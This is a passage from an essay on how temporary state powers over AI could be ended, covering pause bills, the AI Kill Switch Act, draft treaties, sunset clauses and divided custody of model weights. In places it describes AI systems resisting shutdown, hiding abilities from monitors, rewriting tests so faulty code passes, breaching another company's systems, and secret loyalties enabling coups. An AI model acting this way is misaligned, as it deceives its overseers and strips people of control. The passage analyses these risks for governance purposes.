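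This is a serious argument, and the path requirement applies to the race too. Governments could restrict the race, so allowing it is also a policy. Most of the people it endangers have had no chance to accept or reject it, and nobody has shown that it leads to a just society. If the defenders' predictions are right, a government must not simply let the race continue.

But the project does not pass just because the race fails. A government with two unacceptable options should look for a third, and this example has at least one, the licensing body. 80,000 Hours also mentions domestic regulation, international coordination and technical progress in making AI safe. It warns that trying to concentrate power could make the race worse, because others would take bigger risks to avoid losing, and it considers the overall effect on other AI risks unclear.

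Rejecting the project could still make people less likely to end up free. Suppose the race has a 20 percent chance of leaving people free, the halt 45 percent, and the project 51 percent. Someone who looked only at these numbers would choose the project. The halt is still the better choice under the six demands, if it meets them, even though its chance of success is six percentage points lower. Taking the lower chance seems justified to avoid subjecting billions of people to a power that they could not accept. It is less obviously justified if the halt's chance is 5 percent. The world would then be close to the position of the islanders who had only one way to survive, and might have a good excuse for choosing the project.

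The defenders should also have to support their numbers, because the people who know most about the race are running it, and some of them would run the project.

### Do the demands bind companies?

As long as public authorities can stop a leading company, the demands mainly bind the state, which must not let the company grow beyond anyone's control. If the company does grow beyond control, the demands bind it too, because the people it overpowers lose the same liberties they would lose to a government.

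A private company might not be able to become a world government. Forethought considers this less likely than a government-led project becoming one, because the company's home government has far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. Cotra worries that the government might quickly lose this advantage. A company that kept its best AI systems to itself might develop weapons that threaten the US military. If it sold those systems to the government instead, the police and the army could come to depend on AI that was secretly loyal to the company.

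Such a company would find these demands harder to meet than a state would. It has no authority to declare that democracy has stopped working, especially when it would benefit from the declaration. Its directors answer to shareholders, who are a small part of the public. Forethought notes that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested to control political power, and that a chief executive with such systems might outwit the board or ignore it. A company that expects to gain a decisive advantage should therefore accept outside control while others can still impose it.

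A government that takes over the company must meet the same demands. Forethought expects that the government would probably step in if a private company were about to succeed, and that the resulting project would be hasty and exclude other countries. That project could easily have all the faults of the single project described above.

Cotra suggests two milder measures. Governments could require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company has much better AI than its customers. They could also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. Both would need an outside body to check compliance. She prefers these measures to keeping several companies equally advanced, partly because a closer race leaves each company less time for safety. Under demand 2, a government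 that wants to take over the leading company must explain why rules like these would not be enough.

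## What exits do current proposals for AI control contain?

Several lawmakers and researchers want stronger controls than Cotra suggests, and some have published bills or draft treaties. These texts usually describe in detail who would hold the power and what would allow them to use it. They are much vaguer about what would end the power, who would decide that it had ended, and what would come next.

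### Dates and conditions

A government could pause AI training until January 1, 2029, or until a new agency has published safety rules. A date lets everyone see when the pause should end, but the danger may pass before then or remain afterward. A condition can follow the danger more closely, which suits Rawls's demand that a restriction go no further than necessary. However, the pause then continues until somebody declares the condition satisfied.

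Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares several ways of relaxing a treaty limit on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI system, scoring them by judgment rather than measurement. A fixed time limit scores high for verifiability, because nobody can dispute that it has run out, but low for accuracy, because it may run out before anyone has dealt with the risks. Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high for accuracy and medium for verifiability.

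People can manipulate either kind of exit. Developers who expect a limit to expire can prepare a huge training run and start it the next day. If a limit ends after a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep it could cause an accident.

A power that expires on a set date can outlast one that ends when a condition is met, if the date can be extended. Suppose a pause ends when a new agency finishes its rules, and the agency has a 30 percent chance of finishing them each year. The chance that the pause is still in force after five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Now suppose a pause lasts two years at a time, and the legislature has an 80 percent chance of renewing it each time. It comes up for renewal twice in five years, so the chance that it is still in force is 0.8², or 64 percent. Other numbers would reverse the result. To predict how long a power will last, we need to know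 who can renew it or certify that its condition has been met, and what they would gain by keeping it.

### A pause until there are rules

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on September 3, 2026, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. It would stop the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Individuals who broke these rules could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

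A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming" and gave the sponsors' reasons for it. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their systems became too dangerous, but the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Sanders also argued that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. On this view, a few people already have too much control over AI, and the pause would take some of it away.

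The pause ends when an institution is ready, whether or not the danger has passed. This makes the exit achievable, since nobody has to prove that advanced AI is safe. But the agency could write weak rules in a month and end the pause with the danger unchanged. The pause could also continue because the Senate refused to confirm anyone to lead the agency. AI companies would have a reason to push for quick, lenient rules, and people who oppose AI altogether would have a reason to keep the agency from finishing. The sponsors' summary gives no deadline and names no one outside the agency to judge whether its rules are good enough.

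After the pause, the agency would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. In Rawls's terms, a regulation would replace a restriction, and a regulation does not need an exit.

The ban on superintelligence has no exit, and it may not need one, because building superintelligence is not a basic liberty. But the ban covers more than its name suggests. Most people use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, while the sponsors define it to include any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that definition, a prosecutor might argue that some existing systems already qualify. A permanent ban also requires permanent monitoring. If the monitoring ever limited what people may study or discuss, that part of it would have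 to meet the restoration condition, even if the ban itself does not have to.

Sanders had already proposed another kind of exit in March 2026, in a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends the halt. Congress could repeal the halt without this clause, but the clause prevents an agency or a company from arguing that some later AI law ended the halt by implication. Elected legislators would decide when to end the halt, though the president could veto a law that did so.

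### Orders to shut down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give the government a narrower power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security could order such a company to restrict a system or shut it down after deciding, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, that one of these things has happened outside a test:

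- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people died or the damage reached $100 million;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, when unpassed bills lapse. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he will be in a good position to reintroduce it.

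In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) object that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when their use is justified. The Lieu–Moran bill specifies who decides and lists the available measures, from suspending single accounts to a complete shutdown. The objection is much stronger against the bill's triggers. Present coding assistants sometimes rewrite a test so that their faulty program appears to pass, which is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. A secretary who wanted to find a loss-of-control scenario could probably find one most weeks. The order must be "proportionate", so a rigged test should not justify a shutdown, but the secretary also decides what is proportionate.

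The triggers may also be too narrow. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that the sponsors acted days after OpenAI said one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could reply that an agent has left the test once it breaks into another company. They would still have to explain how the bill covers a model that earns nothing because nobody can buy it, and Cotra fears precisely the companies that keep their best systems to themselves. The secretary could close this gap, since the bill lets him redefine the covered companies and systems every year, but he would then be setting the limits of his own power.

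The bill sets no end date for a shutdown order or for the power to issue one. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if he does not answer within five days, the request fails. It can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but only within 60 days. Both reviews consider whether the order was right when the secretary gave it. If a company accepts a shutdown in January because the danger is real, and fixes the problem by June, it has missed both deadlines. Other laws might let the company challenge the order at that point, but the bill does not. The bill never gives the hospitals or newspapers that relied on the system a way to challenge it. The public might also be unable to judge whether the danger had passed, because the bill exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

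These faults matter less than they would in a single AI project, because the secretary would gain the power to stop systems but not to build them. Courts, Congress and rival companies would remain. The bill also requires a company to preserve the system's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and needs to run, so the company could restart it later. The most worrying provision for basic liberties would require companies to be able to cut off any user whom the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. After an incident, he could order them to do it. If people come to depend on AI for news and advice, an official who can disconnect particular people has some power over what they can learn and say.

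### Shutdown powers without a statute

In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Models Go Rogue*, Lieu answers critics by calling it "imperative" that the government have clear authority and a process for shutting down rogue models. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, adds that a developer who notices a problem in another company's system could need hours or days to persuade the right people to turn it off. It argues that governments have no infrastructure for shutting systems down quickly across several companies.

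Recent events support Lieu's point about process. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's argument about an order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The department used export control law to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in practice shut the models down worldwide. Rozenshtein concluded that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law about when, or by what standard, to use it. Rejecting the Lieu–Moran bill would therefore leave officials able to shut models down under even fewer rules than the bill would set. This is a good argument for a statute, though it gives no reason for the statute to lack an end date.

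The government's arrangements for vetting new models are harder to assess. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system and traces it to President Trump's June executive order. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. Rawls's account of the rule of law requires governments to make their laws known, and nobody can hold officials to an exit they have not announced, though it may be reasonable to keep the details of a security test secret.

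Anthropic's draft bill goes furthest in the other direction. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement satisfies Rossiter's condition that those who will use a power should not decide to create it. A judge who had to find a danger imminent could also be asked later to find that it had passed. But the standard may be too strict for a technology whose dangers could become imminent and unstoppable in the same week. A law could instead let officials act first but require them to persuade a judge within days.

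Congress is also debating whether federal AI rules should replace state ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI rules for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers, such as audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws if they are more protective, but the new text has not followed. Lieu also opposes making federal standards a ceiling. This debate matters for exits because a state that can still pass its own laws can act when the federal government uses its powers badly or fails to use them.

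### A treaty of unlimited duration

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Members would have to put any cluster of more than 16 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth) under international monitoring and stop research that would make general AI systems much more capable.

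The treaty has no end date. According to its accompanying explanation, the halt might last decades. The explanation, but not the article on duration, suggests conditions for lifting it: a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. The treaty's Executive Council would have to amend the text unanimously to end the halt. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in force. Other countries can attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, which the council may ignore.

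A country can withdraw from the treaty on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over or destroy its monitored chips and chipmaking equipment. Afterward, other members may still use sanctions, sabotage or military force against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues designed these terms to make leaving unattractive, because one country's departure could restart the race. A country that leaves therefore escapes few of the treaty's restrictions and loses its place at the review conferences. Members may use the same force against a country that never agreed to the treaty.

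The draft has better exits for its most violent measures than for the halt itself. A country that attacks a data center must publicly state what would make it stop, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the head of the treaty's technical body can change the training limits in an emergency, but the change needs the council's approval after thirty days. Either idea could have applied to the whole treaty.

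The ban on research most needs an exit, since it restricts freedom of thought. Scher and colleagues defend it on the grounds that better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large every year to keep the same protection. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about a fifth of a chip after four years, which by MIRI's figures is roughly the capacity of a home computer. Unless some other way can be found to control the systems, the choice is between restricting the work of perhaps tens of thousands of researchers and eventually monitoring nearly everyone's computers. Restricting the researchers seems the lesser evil, as with Rawls's weapons statute, but this justifies the ban only while the danger lasts.

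Finke recommends a treaty that would end after five years. Before then, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit on computing power, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members accepted them, the conditions would govern the next phase. If not, the members could agree to two more years or let the treaty end. Any member could leave on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data center. Finke chose this period so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

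This design uses a date to force a decision about conditions, but it lets one impatient government end the limit before anyone has solved the problem. Few precedents show whether it would work. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. Treaties with and without end dates have failed when a great power no longer wanted them. The treaty limiting missile defenses had no end date, and the United States left it in 2002 after thirty years. New START, which limited nuclear weapons, had a fixed term, and Russia suspended its participation before it expired.

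### An interim project

Forethought's note on world government concerns a body that would build advanced AI, rather than one that would stop others from building it. It favors a project led by several democratic governments under an explicitly interim arrangement. The governments would bind themselves to renegotiate the project's structure after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did. Its reason is that nobody yet knows how to design a good world government for the period after human-level AI, and people would do it better after more thought and with AI's help.

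The note presents its conclusions as weakly held and as work in progress. It argues only that these features become more desirable if the first such project might turn into a world government, not that they are best overall.

The note's case for a coalition of democracies is partly practical. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pushing for one might lead the country to proceed alone. According to the note, even a global vote would leave out most of the beings whose interests are at stake, because they will live in the future. The note also expresses reluctance to give authoritarian governments much formal power, so they would have to rely on the coalition's reassurances.

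Each country in the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries do not have far more votes per person than large ones. The shares would be fixed because AI might let a country increase its population very quickly, for example by creating digital citizens, and under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could take over. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change. Renegotiation would let members correct them, though a country that had gained from the old shares would have reason to refuse.

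When the term in this proposal expires, the rules end, but the project keeps its AI systems and the same governments decide what to do with them. They might share control with everyone, or write a new agreement that keeps everyone else out, so the end of the term is not an exit for people in excluded countries. The note does not specify the number of years or what happens if the talks fail. The members are also expected to use advanced AI to design the next arrangement, so the systems they control might advise them on whether to give up control. An interim structure is still better than a permanent one because it lets the members correct their mistakes.

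An older proposal shows that a deadline does not guarantee a return to equal liberty. In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and robots at its command. It would hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better. After 200 years, it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. People alive when the AI Nanny took control would probably not live to see the handover, and their descendants would then be ruled by the new AI.

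### What happens if nobody acts

| Proposal | Who holds the power | What triggers it | What ends it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's pause | A new federal agency | The law itself | The agency has rules and a review process | Apparently the agency | Permanent regulation, with superintelligence banned |
| Data center halt | The federal government | The law itself | A later law that expressly ends it | Congress, usually with the president | Comprehensive AI legislation |
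| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | An incident outside a test | Not stated | The secretary, or a court on early appeal | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A council of the United States and China | The treaty taking effect | A unanimous amendment | The council | Perhaps a monitored global project |
| Finke's treaty | The member states | The treaty taking effect | Five years, or seven by agreement | The member states | New conditions for raising the limit, or none |
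| Forethought's project | A coalition of democracies | An agreement to build advanced AI | A fixed term, for the rules only | The coalition | A renegotiated structure |

Only Finke's limit would clearly lapse if everyone did nothing. The history of emergency powers suggests that automatic expiry matters less than whether the holder of the power depends on other people. By that test, the Lieu–Moran bill is safer than its lack of an end date suggests, since the secretary needs money from Congress and can lose in court. The council in MIRI's treaty is less safe, because its two members depend on each other but hardly at all on the smaller countries they would restrict. Forethought's project might depend on outsiders least once its systems could do most of the world's work.

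### Is the control worse than the danger?

Some critics reject the whole approach. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2023 that controlling AI worldwide would require so much surveillance and coercion that it would itself be a grave danger. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece about the Lieu–Moran bill, goes further in its title and traces the demand for kill switches to science fiction. The claim about science fiction is hard to sustain after the OpenAI breach. A shutdown could do serious harm if a power grid depended on the system, but the bill directs the secretary to consider that risk and ways to move essential work to a backup.

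Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, says that AI should keep advancing and that people must keep the ability to control what they build. This is a fair defense of a bill that stops one system after an incident, but it does not answer Thierer's objection, which concerns controls on the scale of MIRI's treaty.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the treaty's centralized chips, its monitoring of training and its tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is much more dangerous, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. They also suggest safeguards, such as multilateral control, narrow authority and transparency. Their reply is a persuasive reason to prefer the treaty to the present course, but a less persuasive defense of its unlimited duration, because a treaty with the same limits and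 a five-year term would also prevent such a small group from taking control during that term.

They answer that five years might not be enough. If the term ran out too early and someone built a superintelligence that nobody could control, there would be no second chance. But two governments with permanent control over what researchers may study could also do irreversible damage. Rawls's list of basic liberties suggests treating the two parts of the treaty differently. The limits on chips restrict no basic liberty, so they could last until the council agreed to lift them. The limits on research do restrict basic liberty, so they could lapse every few years unless a wider group of countries, including some outside the council, voted to renew them.

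## How could the return of power be secured?

A promise to give up power is credible only if the holder would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. The committee in charge of a single AI project may sincerely promise in its first year to step down in its fifth. But by then it will control the systems, and the people who trusted it may have no way to make it leave. Economists call this a commitment problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the work that won Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson that year's economics prize, says the problem helps bad institutions survive. Nobody believes a ruler who promises reform, because he will later have a reason to break the promise.

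Suppose the committee would gain 10 by staying on but lose 40 if the public forced it out. If the public has a 30 percent chance of doing so, the expected loss is 12, and the committee is better off leaving. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the expected loss is only 4, and even a committee with the same members is better off staying.

### Concessions the holder can take back

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) used the commitment problem to explain why rich elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to people who would then tax them. The elites could have offered the poor some money instead and kept their power. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes there rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

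In their model, the poor can overthrow the elite in some years but not in others, perhaps because they are not always well organized. In a dangerous year, the elite can tax itself to buy them off. But everyone knows it will stop paying as soon as the danger passes.

Suppose the average income is 100, the poor earn 50 each, and the highest workable tax is 40 percent. In a year with that tax, a poor person keeps 30 and receives 40 from the state, for a total of 70. A revolution would destroy much of the economy but leave each poor person with 65 a year from then on. If four years in five are dangerous and the elite pays only in those years, the poor can expect the equivalent of about 66 a year, counting each year's income as worth nine tenths of the previous year's, so they do slightly better by accepting the payments. If only one year in five is dangerous, they can expect about 56, so they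 should revolt while they can. With the vote, they would get 70 every year, because they would set the tax themselves.

The elite would rather promise to pay 70 in most years, which would cost it less than democracy, but it extends the vote because nobody would believe that promise. Surprisingly, when the poor are a constant threat in the model, the elite's promises become believable and it can keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, with the strongest socialist party of the time, built a welfare state. They later corrected the proposition that sets out when each outcome occurs, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, so no conclusion should depend heavily on the exact dividing line in this example.

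Historians and economists disagree about how well the model fits the past. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that the threat of violence helped bring about reform in Britain, but question whether it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself. Acemoglu and Robinson also grant that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed. But whatever happened in Britain, a concession that the holder of power can withdraw is likely to last only as long as the pressure that produced it.

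In an AI project, the pressure is strongest at the start, when the committee still needs money, chips and engineers from other people. If those people settle for a promise, the committee won't have to keep it until the pressure has gone. They should use the pressure to obtain something the committee cannot take back.

The 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. Argentina gained effective universal male suffrage in 1912 but lost its democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. New voters would like to prevent a coup by promising the rich low taxes, but they too may be unable to make their promise believable. Likewise, a committee that fears punishment after it steps down may not trust a promise of fair treatment. So a secure return of power has to protect the basic liberties of those who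 give it up as well as those of the public.

### How citizens enforce a limit

A constitution cannot enforce itself, so somebody has to act when a ruler breaks it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats this as a coordination problem, in which each citizen's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose a ruler can survive opposition from either of his country's two regions, but not from both. He cancels elections in the north. Losing the vote leaves the northerners 3 units worse off, and protesting leaves each region that does it 1 unit worse off. If both regions protest, he backs down, and the northerners lose only 1. If the northerners protest alone, they lose 4. The southerners have lost nothing yet, so they would lose 1 by protesting and gain nothing, unless they can expect the north to help them in return one day. The ruler can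 also pay the southerners to stay at home.

Weingast concludes that democracy is stable only when officials have an interest in respecting its limits. Clear limits help to create that interest. If the constitution sets an election for the first Sunday in May and none is held, both regions can see this on Monday, and each knows that the other can see it too. But they may never agree on whether a ruler has stayed "longer than necessary". *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) extends the emphasis on coordination to legal order in general.

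An end date is useful even if the person holding power could ignore it, because people then know when to resist together. But they also need a way to resist that would harm his interests.

### When the holder needs nobody

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check that has protected societies for centuries. Anyone who seizes power, or refuses to leave, has always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Because these people can refuse, it is risky for a leader to break a promise to give up power.

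Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group do without them. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Suppose a ruler needs ten commanders to obey him to stay in office, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace nine of them, he needs only one human commander to obey, and his chance rises to 80 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and either obedience or refusal can spread. The risk that refusal spreads gives the ruler another reason to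 prefer AI systems, because identical copies of a system that obeys him will not start a mutiny.

Most armies and ministries still consist of people, and the order in which a state automates them matters. A state that automates its tax office and much of its other office work may keep human soldiers and police officers for years, and they could still refuse an unlawful command. Replacing them would remove the last people whose refusal could stop a ruler from using force.

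### Sunset clauses and rising majorities

A sunset clause gives citizens a clear date on which the power ends unless legislators renew it. How long the power lasts in practice depends on how often they do so. If it is granted for one year at a time and each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, it has a 59 percent chance of surviving five votes and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. On average, it lasts ten years.

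This calculation assumes that the chance of renewal is the same every year, which probably makes the clause look more effective than it is. Suppose the 90 percent is an average of two equally common kinds of country. In the first, the governing party controls the legislature and the probability of renewal is 99 percent. In the second, it is 81 percent. The share of powers that survive five votes is then 65 percent, and the share that survive ten is 51 percent. Because legislatures in the first kind of country renew more often, the surviving powers come increasingly from those countries, where the clause is less effective.

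In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. A simple majority of legislators could approve them for a couple of months. Each renewal would last two months and require 60 percent the first time, 70 percent the second, and 80 percent after that. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension of an emergency and 60 percent for later ones.

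Under Ackerman's rule, a government with 55 of a chamber's 100 seats can pass the first vote alone, but it needs 5 of the 45 opposition members for the second, 15 for the third and 25 for the fourth. If the chances of passing these votes are 90, 60, 30 and 10 percent, the power has only a 1.6 percent chance of surviving all four. With a 90 percent chance at every vote, it would have a 66 percent chance. The rule works because it takes the decision away from the people who usually benefit from the power.

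The rule is weaker when a crisis unites the country. Albert and Roznai note in *Emergency Unamendability* that President George W. Bush's approval reached 90 percent after the September 11 attacks. A leader who stayed that popular for six months might well pass even the last threshold. The rule could also end the power while the danger is still serious, because eventually only 21 members of the chamber are needed to end it. AI companies that wanted to end a two-year halt on training would need to win over only a fifth of the legislature. The rule is therefore better suited to a body that would be more dangerous than the threat it was set up to meet, such as the single project, than to a licensing body that can only stop things.

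A government could also abolish the rule. During its emergency, Turkey amended its constitution to strengthen the presidency, and afterward the president no longer needed emergency powers. Albert and Roznai consider whether constitutions should forbid amendments during an emergency. A ban would stop a government from exploiting the crisis, but it would also stop legislators from fixing constitutional flaws that the crisis had exposed. For temporary powers, a narrower ban covering only the rules on renewal, elections and the courts seems enough.

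### Someone else to end the power

Rossiter wanted someone other than the holder of a power to decide when it ends. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarizes a related point that Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North made about seventeenth-century England: a rule has very different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when he cannot. If the committee can extend its own term, the term has little effect on what anyone expects. A holder may even gain by accepting an outside judge, since people will not lend money or soldiers to someone whose promises are worthless.

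Among people, one check on power can fail while others still work. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a central bank may explain its reasoning badly and still have to testify before legislators, who can appoint different leaders. These other checks can work because legislators have staff economists and can see for themselves whether prices are rising too fast.

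The outside body that judges whether the emergency is over needs to be independent of the AI project. Suppose a court has to decide each year whether the danger has passed, and its only evidence comes from the project's own systems. The committee holding power then effectively makes the decision, because it controls what the court sees. A legislature has a different weakness, since members of the governing party may vote as their leaders tell them. The judging body should therefore have its own inspectors and budget, and the committee should have no say in appointing it.

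Even a well-informed judge may give an order that nobody carries out. Rost writes that an override is insufficient "if the practical capacity to exercise it is absent". A court ordinarily relies on police officers and officials to carry out its orders, and AI might replace them. It would be better if the holder needed something from the outside body every month.

### Dividing custody of the weights and chips

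Nobody can run an AI system without its weights, so if several parties shared control of them, a committee could not simply keep the system after its term ended.

Cryptographers know how to split a secret in this way. The project would encrypt its weights and divide the key among, say, five custodians, so that any three could reconstruct it but no two could learn anything about it. A method Adi Shamir published in 1979 hides the key in a curve and gives each custodian one point on it. Three points determine a parabola, but many parabolas pass through any two. If each custodian independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are is about 0.9 percent. But if all five live in one country, its government might pressure them all at once, so they should come from different countries and institutions.

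A divided key protects a system in storage better than one in use. The project has to decrypt the weights to run them, and an engineer with access to the machines might then make a copy. The committee could also use the system to train a successor whose weights the custodians have never seen. Custody therefore has to cover the chips too. Chips could in principle require a new license every month, signed by three of the five custodians, and stop working without it. This would act as a sunset clause unless the committee could bypass the hardware lock.

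Dividing only the chips would offer less protection. Suppose three governments each host a third of the project's computing capacity, and one of them seizes its share. It would train new systems more slowly, but running an existing system takes far less computing power than training it, so a third of the capacity might be enough to take over the other two countries.

Outsiders also have some leverage, at least at first. Forethought notes that other countries could gain access to a leading government's weights by threatening war or cutting off components it needs to make chips. This would be less likely to work against a coalition that contained the whole supply chain for chips. Adding members to a project therefore gives it more internal checks but may leave fewer outsiders who can resist it. Letting each member stop its own deliveries without the others' consent would preserve some of that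 pressure.

Any custodian powerful enough to stop an abuse may also stop something useful. Three reluctant custodians out of five could shut down a system during an attack, and a rival could try to bribe them. Requiring more custodians to agree makes the system harder to misuse but easier to paralyze. Monthly licenses are a reasonable compromise, because the project can act quickly during the month and has to justify itself at the end.

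### AI for legislatures, courts and the opposition

Public bodies could check a project's claims more easily if they had capable AI of their own. A legislature could use it to examine the project's safety reports or look for secret loyalties in software the government plans to buy. A court could use it to judge whether a technical excuse for delay made sense. Opposition parties could use it to answer the project's arguments, which matters because AI can already persuade people better than expert debaters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several parties so that no small group has sole access.

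How much this helps depends on how far behind the public systems are. Suppose the legislature gets each model three months after the project does. If capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every year, the project is 19 percent ahead. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same delay puts the project ahead by a factor of eight. A law that guaranteed access after three months would then become nearly useless, even if everyone obeyed it. A better law would guarantee access on the day the project starts using a model internally.

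The overseers' systems may also come from the people they oversee. If a company sells the same model to the president and to the opposition, a secret loyalty in it would affect both. Buying from different suppliers reduces the risk, although all of them may depend on the same few chipmakers. The opposition could also misuse its systems, for example to plan its own seizure of power. Running the opposition's copies on secure machines that log their use and block the most dangerous tasks would partly address this.

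*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a broader system of checks, in which advanced AI is a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises, and each actor checks the others much as branches of government do. The paper acknowledges that checks and balances presuppose a governance structure that can distribute power. But once one body controls all the best AI systems, it can decide whether to hand any over.

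### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace soldiers and officials, they could also take over the duty to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. Agents here are systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. They would refuse to do what would be illegal for a person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before government officials give agents public power, someone should verify that the agents will obey the law even when their superiors tell them not to.

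This could give sunset clauses the force they lack. Suppose the law creating the project ends the project's authority on June 30, and on July 1 the committee orders its systems to disable a rival's data center. Systems that follow the law would refuse, as a loyal officer might, and the committee would have to find people or other machines to do it. Refusing is also safer than asking AI systems to enforce the law against their operators, because people remain in charge after a mistaken refusal but may not after a mistaken arrest.

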